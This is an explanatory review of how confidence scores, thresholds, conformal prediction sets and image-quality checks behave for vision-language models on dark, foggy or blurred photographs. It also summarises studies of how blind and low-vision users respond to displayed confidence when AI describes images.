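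To check whether the picture is causing a low score, someone can alter it slightly several times, ask the same question each time, and count the different meanings among the answers. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Visual Semantic Entropy*. They found that when they also reworded the question, most of the variation in the answers came from the wording. If small changes in brightness switch the answer between "kettle" and "teapot", the picture is probably ambiguous to the model. If every answer means "kettle", the low score may be due to wording, although a model can also make the same mistake every time.

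### Right answers below the threshold

A threshold chosen on clear photographs can withhold many right answers on poor ones. Ferdous chose a token probability threshold at which each compressed Qwen2-VL model answered 90% of clean food photographs, then applied it unchanged to damaged copies. The table shows low light and glare at their most severe levels.

| Model and condition | Images answered | Right, among those answered | Wrong answers, as a share of all images |
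|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, clean | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| 7B, low light | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| 7B, glare | 44% | 100% | 0% |
| 2B, clean | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| 2B, low light | 48% | 88% | 6% |
| 2B, glare | 65% | 82% | 12% |

In severe low light, about two thirds of the answers withheld from the 7B model were right, compared with about one third for the 2B model. The 7B model was right on 80% of all images. The threshold let through its answers on 39% of images, all correct, and withheld the other 61%, so it withheld right answers on 41% of images (0.41/0.61). The 2B model was right on 59% of images, including about 42% above the threshold, which leaves 17% among the 52% withheld (0.17/0.52). Both shares are calculated from Ferdous's rounded figures.

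About two-thirds of the 7B model's low-scoring answers were therefore correct, so treating a low score as a mistake would usually have been wrong. The threshold was still effective, because it withheld all of the model's errors.

Under severe glare, the 2B model's threshold failed in the opposite way, letting through wrong answers on 12% of all images, six times as many as on clean photographs. Some of that may be due to the model's bare replies, whose token probabilities aren't comparable with those of its other replies.

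Ferdous's conclusion that the larger model's threshold can be trusted on degraded images rests on little evidence. Each condition has about 100 photographs, and 39 right answers out of 39 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

The 7B model could still recognise most of the dark photographs. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) tested what happens when a model can recognise almost nothing. They added artificial fog or underwater colouring to up to 1,000 photographs and asked five small open models which of four options named the object marked by a red box. For the three models with published figures, answers to the murkier pictures with a token probability of at least 0.9 were right only 45% to 50% of the time. In the thickest fog, those models' AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.54, so no threshold would have separated right answers from wrong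 ones.

One model, Qwen3-VL-2B, had an average token probability of 0.82 when the picture was a plain grey rectangle. Its score evidently depended on something other than the image's content, perhaps a bias toward certain options. Testing a model on blank images is an easy way to find out how high its score can be without visual evidence, and a threshold below that level would let guesses through.

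*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar failure with video. Withholding low-scoring answers appeared to work on familiar material, but the model's confidence didn't fall enough when the evidence was degraded.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

Google Cloud tells users of its image classifiers to choose their own threshold, and provides a slider that shows the effect on test images. It notes that a higher threshold typically raises precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, and lowers recall, the share of correct labels that the model finds. Which trade-off is better depends on the consequences of a mistake, which the slider can't show.

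Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, and suppose that a right answer costs nothing. Giving the answer then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}}$, while withholding it and doing something else costs $C_{\text{defer}}$. Answering is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}} < C_{\text{defer}}, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{defer}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

Under Chow's rule, a deferral cost of 0.2 relative to an error gives a threshold of 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to show that the exact probability often doesn't matter. The decision is the same whether the chance of being right is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above the threshold. Calibration matters most near the threshold, where a small error in the score can change the decision.

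Suppose someone who wants to know what a medicine bottle contains rates the trouble of asking a pharmacist as 1 and the harm of taking the wrong medicine as 100. The threshold is then 1 − 1/100, or 0.99. For a caption in a holiday album, they rate typing it themselves as 1 and a wrong caption as 2, so the threshold is 1 − 1/2, or 0.50. If typing a caption bothered them just as much as a wrong one, the threshold would be 0 and the model should always answer.

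Both thresholds are right only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose that on dark photographs, medicine labels with a score just above 0.99 are right only 90% of the time. Accepting each answer then has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100, or 10, compared with 1 for asking the pharmacist. If holiday captions with a score of 0.60 are right only 40% of the time, accepting each one has an expected loss of 0.60 × 2, or 1.2, compared with 1 for typing it. The scores are too high by 20 points on the captions and about 9 points on the medicine labels, but relying on them does far more harm on the labels.

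Temperature scaling fitted on clear photographs can't be relied on to fix this, for the reasons given earlier. A tester can instead mark the model's answers on dark photographs and look for a score above which at least 99% are right. There may be no such score, in which case the model shouldn't answer questions about medicine from dark photographs at all. Checking a threshold takes many photographs, because ruling out an error rate above 1% requires about 300 answers above the threshold with no mistakes.

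Answers above a threshold can have a high average accuracy even when some of them should have been withheld. Suppose the consequences of errors require each answer to have at least a 90% chance of being right, and 100 answers clear the threshold. Ninety have high scores and a 99% chance of being right, while ten are barely above the threshold and have a 60% chance. The average is about 95%, but the ten should have been withheld. The tester therefore needs to check the accuracy of answers just above the threshold separately.

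The cost of deferring can vary too, because retaking a picture is easy in a kitchen with a lamp and hard on a moving bus. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows the cost of rejection to differ for each input, which would give each photograph its own threshold. It also says that the probability Chow's rule needs is hard to estimate with deep neural networks.

### Choosing what to do instead of answering

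Retaking the photograph helps if darkness, blur or bad framing caused the low score, but not if the cause is two labels that mean the same thing. Retaking it can also be difficult. Nine participants in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), a study of blind and low-vision people, had trouble framing a picture.

Garg and colleagues recommend guiding users before, during and after they take a picture, such as by warning them about the lighting or giving continuous feedback on the camera angle. Some people in their survey worried that someone with several disabilities would find this guidance harder to use. Garg and colleagues argue that developers should first improve the models instead of leaving users to take better photographs.

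A less specific description needs less evidence. Suppose a model gives "teapot" 0.50, "kettle" 0.40 and "jug" 0.10, and the threshold is 0.85. No single label passes, but "a teapot or a kettle" does, at 0.90, and so does "something for pouring", which covers all three. Naming the two alternatives is more useful than the general description, and a user who knows they don't own a teapot can work out the answer. But a general description of a medicine bottle as "a bottle of tablets" may be right and still be no help. And if the original scores were overconfident, their total can be too.

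Asking a person helps with more causes of a low score than the other responses do, but it takes time and may mean sending a stranger a picture of a prescription bottle. Someone in the same room can pick up the bottle and read it, but a person who sees only the same dark photo may not recognise the object either, as happened with many of the dark VizWiz photographs.

Instead of using a threshold, a developer can let the model decline to answer. Declining avoids a wrong answer but leaves the user without one, so it makes most sense when a mistake would be serious and no better response is available. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, found that telling models to abstain when uncertain made them much more reliable on natural images. It didn't work for classifying galaxies by shape, which they attribute to a lack of specialised knowledge.

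The wording of an "I don't know" option can greatly affect how often a model chooses it. Fauzan and Surya added a fifth option to their questions, either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know". At a visibility of 7.8 metres in fog, Qwen3-VL-2B was right on 38% of questions when it had to answer. It chose the first wording on 85% of questions and the second on 53%. For two of the other models, the wording made little difference at that visibility.

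SmolVLM2 chose the "too unclear" option on 96% of questions about clean photographs, although it was 85% accurate on them when it had to answer. The format of the question also mattered. When asked whether the box contained a particular object, the other four models chose "too unclear" on at most 10% of questions at 7.8 metres. In the thickest fog, they answered "no" to almost everything when they had to choose between yes and no. Testing the option on both clear and poor photographs, with the kinds of question users will ask, would reveal both problems.

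### Checking the photograph before the model answers

An image-quality check measures the photograph and can reject a bad one before it reaches the model. A simple version averages the brightness of all the pixels and prompts the user to turn on a lamp if the average is below a set limit. This can catch a dark photograph even when the model's score stays high because the object's outline includes a spout.

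Ferdous recommends this kind of check for severe low light, and Fauzan and Surya suggest one for fog and murky water, but none of them tested it.

By Ferdous's figures, a check that rejected every severely darkened photograph would have removed the 2B model's wrong answers on 6% of the images, but also its right answers on about 42%. For the 7B model, it would have removed right answers on 39% of the images and no wrong ones, because the threshold had already withheld all the errors. The brightness limit should therefore depend on the model. A tester can darken good photographs in steps to find the level at which answers with confidence above the threshold are no longer accurate enough for the intended use.

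A single measurement for the whole picture can also mislead. A good photograph of the night sky has a low average brightness. In fog, much depends on how far away the object is. The formula that Fauzan and Surya used gives the share of an object's light that reaches the camera from a distance of $z$ metres when the visibility is $V$ metres:

$$t = e^{-3.912\,z/V}$$

At a visibility of 7.8 metres, 61% of the light from an object one metre away reaches the camera, but less than 0.1% of the light from an object 14 metres away does. A quality check on the whole photograph could therefore reject it even though the nearby object is easy to recognise. Measuring quality around the object would be better, but the software would have to find the object first.

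A quality check can't replace the threshold, because a bright, sharp photograph can still show an object that isn't on the label list. Using the check first and then the threshold covers more causes than using either alone. If the check rejects the picture, the user also knows that a new photograph might help.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels. If its assumptions hold, it guarantees that the set contains the right label at least as often as the user asked for, such as 90% of the time.

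In the simplest version, someone takes $n$ labelled photographs that the model didn't train on and records 1 minus the probability that the model gave each right label. They sort these numbers from smallest to largest. For a target of $1-\alpha$, the cut-off $\hat{q}$ is the number in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 photographs and a target of 90%, $k$ is 90. Suppose the 90th number is 0.85. The set for a new photograph then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives "teapot" 0.50, "kettle" 0.40 and "jug" 0.10, the set is "teapot" and "kettle".

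The guarantee assumes that the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99. Its number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. According to *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026), this doesn't require a correct model, but it doesn't ensure small sets either. A poor model can meet the target by returning large sets.

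The assumption fails when the new photographs are darker or blurrier than the calibration photographs. In the dark kitchen, the classifier gave "teapot" 0.89 and "kettle" 0.09, so the set would contain only "teapot". The user would get the wrong label with a 90% guarantee that no longer applied.

Sharma and Dutta measured this on ImageNet with three CLIP-type models. They used a version of the method that adds labels from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a cut-off. They set the cut-off on clean images for a 90% target. The table gives the share of sets that contained the right label, averaged over noise, JPEG compression and motion blur. This share is also called coverage, but it differs from the share of images answered above a threshold.

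| Model | Mildest damage | Most severe damage |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.5% | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 88.4% | 75.6% |
| SigLIP | 88.5% | 70.0% |

The sets grew as the pictures got worse, but not by enough to include the right label reliably. With the heaviest noise, they averaged 146 to 271 labels, depending on the model, which is too many to help anyone identify an object. Even at that size, SigLIP's sets included the right label only 53% of the time.

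The sets can miss some objects nearly every time even when the overall figure is good. On sketches, about 86% of sets contained the right label, but for 10% to 12% of object types the share was below 70%, and for the worst type it was zero. The sets were also less reliable when the model's top label was wrong, which is when the user most needs an alternative. They contained the right label only 65% to 75% of the time in those cases, compared with 97% to 99% when the top label was right.

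A large label set can serve as a warning, as a low score can. Sharma and Dutta kept only sketches with sets of five labels or fewer. This left 47% of the sketches for CLIP, and their sets contained the right label 88% of the time. For SigLIP, the figures were 74% and 90%. But the top score was about as good as set size for choosing which pictures to withhold, so someone who only wants a threshold gains little from computing the sets.

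Some versions of conformal prediction allow for some difference between the calibration photographs and new ones. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that, on damaged ImageNet pictures, these versions included the right label more often than the standard method. The user has to choose in advance how large a difference to allow for. A larger allowance makes the sets of possible labels longer, and severe damage can still exceed it.

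Calibrating on poor photographs is a simpler option. When Sharma and Dutta set the cut-off on sketches and used it on ordinary photographs, the sets contained the right label about 93% of the time, above the 90% target. They warn that this may not hold for other kinds of images. As with temperature scaling, a tester could fit separate cut-offs for clear and dark photographs. The guarantee would then apply to dark photographs like those in the dark calibration group. Each group needs at least 9 labelled photographs for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target. With fewer, the formula gives a position past the end of the list, and the set has to include every label.

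## What people do with the scores they are shown

A well-chosen threshold or a calibrated score is useful only if people act on it. Three claims about how people act need different evidence: that they believe wrong descriptions when they see no score, that a displayed score changes how much they believe a description, and that a badly calibrated score makes their decisions worse. If people ignored scores, they could still believe wrong descriptions, but a badly calibrated score would not make their decisions worse.

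A score can make people more doubtful of everything, or it can make them more discerning, meaning that they accept right descriptions more readily than wrong ones. A simple measure of discernment is

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

Suppose someone accepts 95% of correct descriptions and 50% of wrong ones, a difference of 45 points. If seeing confidence scores lowers those rates to 75% and 30%, the person has become more doubtful but no better at telling correct descriptions from wrong ones, because the difference is still 45 points. If the rates fall to 93% and 20% instead, the difference grows to 73 points, and the person has become much more discerning.

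### Believing wrong descriptions without a score

In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri gave 12 blind and low-vision people 15 grocery products and a phone with URCam, an app trained to recognise those products. At home, each participant photographed every product twice, listened to the app's label, and said whether it was right and how certain they were.

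The labels were right 76% of the time, and participants caught an average of 49% of the wrong ones. Across all their answers combined, they accepted about 96% of the right labels and 54% of the wrong ones. Their certainty was a poor guide to whether a label was right, since they were certain or very certain in 90% of the cases where they accepted a right label and 84% of those where they accepted a wrong one. These figures imply that about one in seven of the labels they accepted with certainty was wrong, and about one in five of those they accepted with doubts.

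Practice didn't help participants catch more errors. They caught 51% in their first round and 46% in their second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second round they decided faster, taking 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8, but were less certain, mainly because the app gave inconsistent labels. One participant noticed a mistake only when the app labelled two cans of different flavours as apricot.

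Errors were easier to catch when the two products felt different, as diced tomatoes and chicken broth do. Cans of Coke and Diet Coke feel the same, so a confidence score might be the only clue that the label is wrong. Even so, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that finding errors was difficult.

URCam used its confidence scores only to decide when to say "Don't know", which it did if the score was below 0.4 or the probability was spread too evenly over the labels. Otherwise it read out the label alone, so a label that barely passed these checks sounded the same as one with a score of 0.99. About a quarter of the labels it read out were wrong.

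Participants kept taking photographs until the app gave them a label, which can undermine a confidence threshold. Suppose 20% of photographs of a hard-to-recognise can produce the right label, 20% a wrong one, and 60% "Don't know". Someone who takes one photograph hears a wrong label 20% of the time, but someone who keeps trying until they hear a label gets a wrong one 50% of the time. Testers should therefore count mistakes per object as well as per photograph.

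A "don't know" reply also includes no reason. After 216 such replies, participants rotated the object to show another side 119 times, which wouldn't help if the room was too dark. Hong and Kacorri had a category for changing the lighting but recorded no cases of it.

Garg and colleagues found the same uncertainty in their survey of 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI tools to describe images. When a tool rejected a photograph as not good enough, only six felt very or extremely confident that they knew why. One wrote that it was hard to tell "if it's a lighting, placement, or angle issue".

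More than half of the respondents said they checked product captions with a sighted person "rarely" or less often, and 39 of the 86 would usually rely on AI alone to read a medicine label. Respondents ranked captions that left out something important as the most common error and completely invented captions as the least common. The true order could be different, because people can report only the errors they notice. Someone who wants to know a product's brand will notice if the caption omits it, but may not notice if the caption gets it wrong.

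Some respondents caught errors because they already knew something about the product, such as one who heard the name of a medicine they had never taken. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026), an interview study of 19 blind and low-vision people, also found that checking was easiest for those with background knowledge. People are therefore least able to catch errors when they know nothing about the object, which is often why they asked about it.

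Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, report on a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind. Of 290 blind and low-vision people who used AI descriptions, 61 (21%) said a mistake had hurt them, compared with about 9% of sighted users. Hanuschock and Silverman suggest this is because blind people can't check the descriptions against the picture, and because they use them for more serious tasks. Another likely reason is that blind and low-vision people use the descriptions more often, since 51% did so daily, compared with 9% of sighted users.

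The 21% includes mistakes that people caught in time, so it isn't a rate of actual injury. One participant asked for the directions on a tube of skin medication, and the AI told them to chew four tablets twice a day.

This is good evidence that people believe many wrong descriptions, but it doesn't show that a score would have helped. None of these researchers compared people who received a score with people who didn't.

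### How the wording of a score changes trust

*Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) directly studied how people respond to displayed confidence. The researchers first interviewed six blind Twitter users as they went through 14 tweets with images. Microsoft's software had captioned most of the images, and four captions were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that some captions would be wrong, and explained that phrases such as "I'm 98% sure" showed how confident the software was.

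Participants still found ways to make wrong captions fit. One tweet by Hillary Clinton disputed the idea that "our best days are behind us" and included a picture of her walking onto a stage. The caption opened with a warning of low confidence and described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reasoned that it would make sense if the man was old. She had said she trusted the captions only 50% and normally asked her daughter before sharing a picture, but thought she would probably have shared this one.

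One participant took the uncertainty in one caption as a sign that the picture was bad. Another called the confidence levels the least useful information he received, because he thought everyone would know that a computer had written the captions.

MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Each heard ten tweets with captions in one of four wordings. For a score of 80%, the captions opened like this:

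| | Stressing the chance of being right | Stressing the chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "There's an 80% chance that's…" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's…" |
| Words | "I'm really confident that's…" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong", followed by the guess |

The researchers chose four captions that matched the text of their tweets well, four that matched badly, and two in between. Participants rated how much they trusted each caption and how much it helped them understand the image.

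| Average rating | Stressing being right | Stressing error |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in mismatched captions, out of 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Helpfulness of mismatched captions, out of 5 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Helpfulness of matching captions, out of 5 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

MacLeod and colleagues found that stressing the chance of error made people trust mismatched captions less, but didn't change their trust in matching ones or in the software overall. Trust didn't differ significantly between confidence given as a number and confidence given in words. They therefore recommend wording that stresses the chance of error, and leave the choice between numbers and words to designers.

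These results look like greater discernment, since helpfulness fell for mismatched captions and rose for matching ones. But the rise is much less secure than the fall. Each person rated four captions of each kind, and the reported effect sizes imply that the tests treated the 400 ratings as if they came from 400 people. This overstates the evidence, because one person's ratings tend to be similar. If $\rho$ is the correlation between them, a rough correction is

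$$z_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + 3\rho}}$$

The drop in trust has a $z$ of 3.37, which would fall below the usual cut-off of 1.96 only if the correlation exceeded about 0.65. The rise in helpfulness has a $z$ of 2.36, which would fall below it if the correlation exceeded about 0.15.

A caption that matches the text can also be wrong. One of the four described two otters as a bear, which suited a tweet about wildlife, and another mistook a plate of pasta with pesto for one with broccoli. People who rely more on matching captions will also rely more on mistakes like these. The experiment therefore shows that wording can make people more suspicious of odd captions, but not that it makes them better at spotting wrong ones.

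Part of the effect may also come from how strong the words were. For the lowest scores, one group heard "I'm only sort of confident" and the other heard "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is", which expresses far more doubt. The percentages make a fairer comparison because 10% right and 90% wrong mean the same thing, though one listed pair, 23% right and 67% wrong, doesn't sum to 100% and may be a misprint. MacLeod and colleagues don't report the effect of stressing error for the percentages alone.

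The reported confidence score made surprisingly little difference to how much people trusted a caption. On a three-point scale, trust averaged 2.0 for captions with high scores and 1.96 for those with low scores, a statistically significant difference. The four lowest scores ran from 5% to 25% and the four highest from 94% to 99%. A finer trust scale might have shown a larger difference.

### Conveying confidence by voice

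Screen-reader users hear captions, so a doubtful tone could convey low confidence without lengthening the caption. In *Toward Effective Communication of AI-Based Decisions in Assistive Tools*, Akter, Swaminathan and Kapadia (2024) tested whether people would still recognise the tone in sped-up speech, which many blind people prefer. They played 151 visually impaired and 170 sighted people recordings of actors speaking three short sentences in a confident or doubtful voice. Each person heard the recordings at one of four speeds and rated the speaker's confidence from 1 to 5.

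| Speed | Confident recordings | Doubtful recordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.46 | 1.97 | 1.49 |
| 1.5 times | 3.68 | 1.97 | 1.71 |
| 2 times | 3.47 | 2.29 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 times | 3.38 | 2.23 | 1.16 |

Visually impaired listeners could tell the two tones apart at every speed, but the difference in their ratings shrank at double speed, mostly because they rated the doubtful voices as less doubtful. Someone who listens that fast might therefore miss some warnings. Sighted listeners did about as well at double speed as at normal speed.

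The sentences were neutral statements such as "He is on a new medication", not descriptions of pictures, and participants didn't have to make any decisions. Two tones can't distinguish a score of 0.7 from one of 0.9. Tone might work best as a warning that a caption's score is below a threshold, with the number available on request.

### Showing people where descriptions disagree

A single score for a long description can't show which detail to doubt. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tried showing disagreements between descriptions instead. They collected nine descriptions of each image, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Another model broke these into separate claims and combined them into one long description that included alternatives, such as a table with a "marble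 or glass or wood top". It also produced a short summary of agreements and disagreements.

Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried to find unreliable claims in descriptions of nine images. They got one description for three of the images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined version with its summary for the other three. They had up to four minutes per image. The researchers counted a claim as unreliable if it was wrong, impossible to verify from the image, or an opinion. The table's counts of rightly and wrongly flagged claims exclude opinions.

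| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image, all kinds | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Rightly flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Share rightly flagged | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined version as with one description, and the share of flags that were correct rose from 78% to 88%. That rise could be chance, because participants flagged so few claims in single descriptions, but there is no sign that they were flagging claims at random. If they had only become more doubtful, they would probably have flagged many more true claims by mistake, and the share of correct flags would have fallen.

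The result was similar for the three images that Chen and colleagues chose for their poor quality. Participants rightly flagged 11 claims and wrongly flagged three when they had one description. When they had the combined version, they rightly flagged 49 and wrongly flagged four.

However, the 4.9 figure doesn't measure how much better people became at finding errors, because nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and probably more wrong ones. Suppose a single description has two unreliable claims and a person finds one, while the combined version has ten and the person finds five. That person has flagged five times as many unreliable claims but caught half in both cases. Chen and colleagues don't report how many unreliable claims each version contained, so readers can't calculate the share that participants caught, or their discernment.

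The fall in perceived reliability from 5.78 to 3.93 is also hard to interpret, because the lower rating may be more realistic or may be too low. Participants knew that their task was to find errors, and would probably notice fewer in everyday use, such as while cooking dinner.

### What agreement can miss

When participants had several descriptions, the descriptions differed on at least 94% of the claims participants flagged. Looking for differences doesn't reveal a mistake that every description contains. If all three models detect a spout in the dark photograph and label the kettle a teapot, the summary will list "teapot" under agreements. One participant said that agreement among the models made her feel "pretty secure".

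How often the models agree on a wrong answer depends on whether they fail on the same pictures. Suppose each of three models misidentifies the object in 40% of dark photographs. If their failures were independent, all three would be wrong on 6.4% of the photographs. If they all failed on the same photographs, that figure would be 40%. The true figure is probably in between, since darkness obscures the same details for every model. Even when all three are wrong, they may name different objects, and that disagreement would still warn the user.

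The captions that Garg and colleagues marked could give a better estimate. All four models described the same poor photographs, so someone could count how often two or more of them named the same wrong product. It would also help to separate agreement between models from agreement among one model's own answers, because a single model may only be repeating its mistake.

Chen and colleagues list different images as another possible source of variation, but their prototype used only one image at a time. If a photograph is dark, a second one taken with a lamp on would probably reveal more than a tenth description of the first.

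Users can also mistake agreement between descriptions for a confidence score. The prototype could describe a table's material as "marble (56%) or glass (33%) or wood (11%)", meaning that five of the nine descriptions said marble, three said glass and one said wood. One participant judged a description unreliable because it had no "strong percentages". Nobody had tested whether claims with 56% agreement are right 56% of the time.

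Disagreement between descriptions can also make people doubt true claims. One participant flagged a correct mention of Romania in a description of a map because other descriptions left it out.

When people had only one description, they relied on how it sounded. Of their 24 claims, they flagged 13 because details were missing and five because the language was uncertain. One participant found a chart description very reliable because it contained no words such as "perhaps", but it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. A confident style can therefore influence people as a high score would, even when no score is shown.

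### When the displayed score is wrong

In the experiment by MacLeod and colleagues, a tweet about an alligator on a golf course included a picture of the alligator, but the caption gave a 98% chance that it was a horse. The version that put confidence into words and stressed error read "There's no way I'm wrong about this". The broccoli caption, at 94%, was also wrong, so at least two of the four highest-scoring captions contained a serious mistake.

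The researchers picked these images by hand, so this is weak evidence of how well the software was calibrated in general. They also didn't report separate results for the alligator, which would have been a useful comparison because the tweet's text contradicted the caption while the score supported it.

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compares how much people's accuracy improved with advice from AI whose stated confidence was too high, too low or well calibrated. Underconfident AI reduced the improvement by increasing disuse, which usually means rejecting correct advice. The estimated effect was −9.1 (95% interval −13.3 to −4.8). Overconfident AI led people to adopt more of its advice, which increased their accuracy by an estimated 2.9 (interval 0.8 to 4.9).

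The second figure covers only the effect of adopting more advice, so it doesn't show that overconfidence is good for people. The analysis treats misuse, which usually means following wrong advice, as a separate effect. Adopting more advice helps when the AI is right more often than the person. Suppose someone would be right 60% of the time alone, and the AI is right 75% of the time on clear photographs and 50% of the time on dark ones. Following the AI every time would raise the person's accuracy to 75% on clear photographs and lower it to 50% on dark ones. An overconfident score may therefore do no harm on clear photographs but a lot of harm on dark ones.

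A wrong score could affect a blind person's decisions more, because a sighted person can also look at the picture and overrule a score that seems absurd. But in the caption experiment, reported confidence had only a tiny effect on trust, which suggests that some people hardly use the score at all. We can't tell from experiments with sighted people which of these matters more.

Organisations can also misunderstand a vendor's score. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon Rekognition to compare photographs of members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. At the default threshold of 80%, Rekognition falsely matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should use a much higher threshold.

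That dispute is only an analogy, because it was about scores for how similar two faces are, not how likely a label is to be right, but it shows how misleading the percentage can be. All 28 matches at the 80% threshold were wrong, though a reader might expect about 80% of them to be correct. Comparing 535 members with 25,000 photographs takes more than 13 million comparisons, so even a very low rate of false matches will produce some errors. Whoever was right about the threshold, many customers will leave a default setting unchanged.

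### Testing decisions on poor photographs

To find out whether confidence scores help people when their photos are poor, a study would have to vary photo quality, show people the scores, and record what they decide. The three main studies of blind users each did only part of this.

| | Photograph quality | Sign of confidence | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Kacorri | Not varied on purpose | "Don't know" at low scores | Accepted or rejected labels |
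| MacLeod and colleagues | Not varied | Score in numbers or words | Rated trust and helpfulness |
| Chen and colleagues | Three poor images out of nine | Agreement among descriptions | Flagged claims and rated reliability |

A study could combine them by giving blind participants cans that feel identical and photographing each can in bright and dim light. Participants would hear the model's description with no score, its original score, or a score corrected for dim photographs. They would then choose whether to use the can, take another photograph or ask for help, with a small penalty for each delay and a larger one for using the wrong can. Recording these choices matters because people's stated trust can differ from what they do, as it did for the woman who would have shared the skateboard picture.

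The study should also include scores that differ in how well they separate right descriptions from wrong ones. Suppose the model is right about 60 of 100 dim photographs and its original score is always 0.90. People who trust that score would use the wrong can 40 times. If the corrected score is always 0.60, they might ask for help with all 100, which would prevent the 40 mistakes but lead to 60 unnecessary requests. The correction would make them more doubtful of dim photographs, but their discernment would be zero with either score. To improve it, they would need a score that is usually higher when the description is right.
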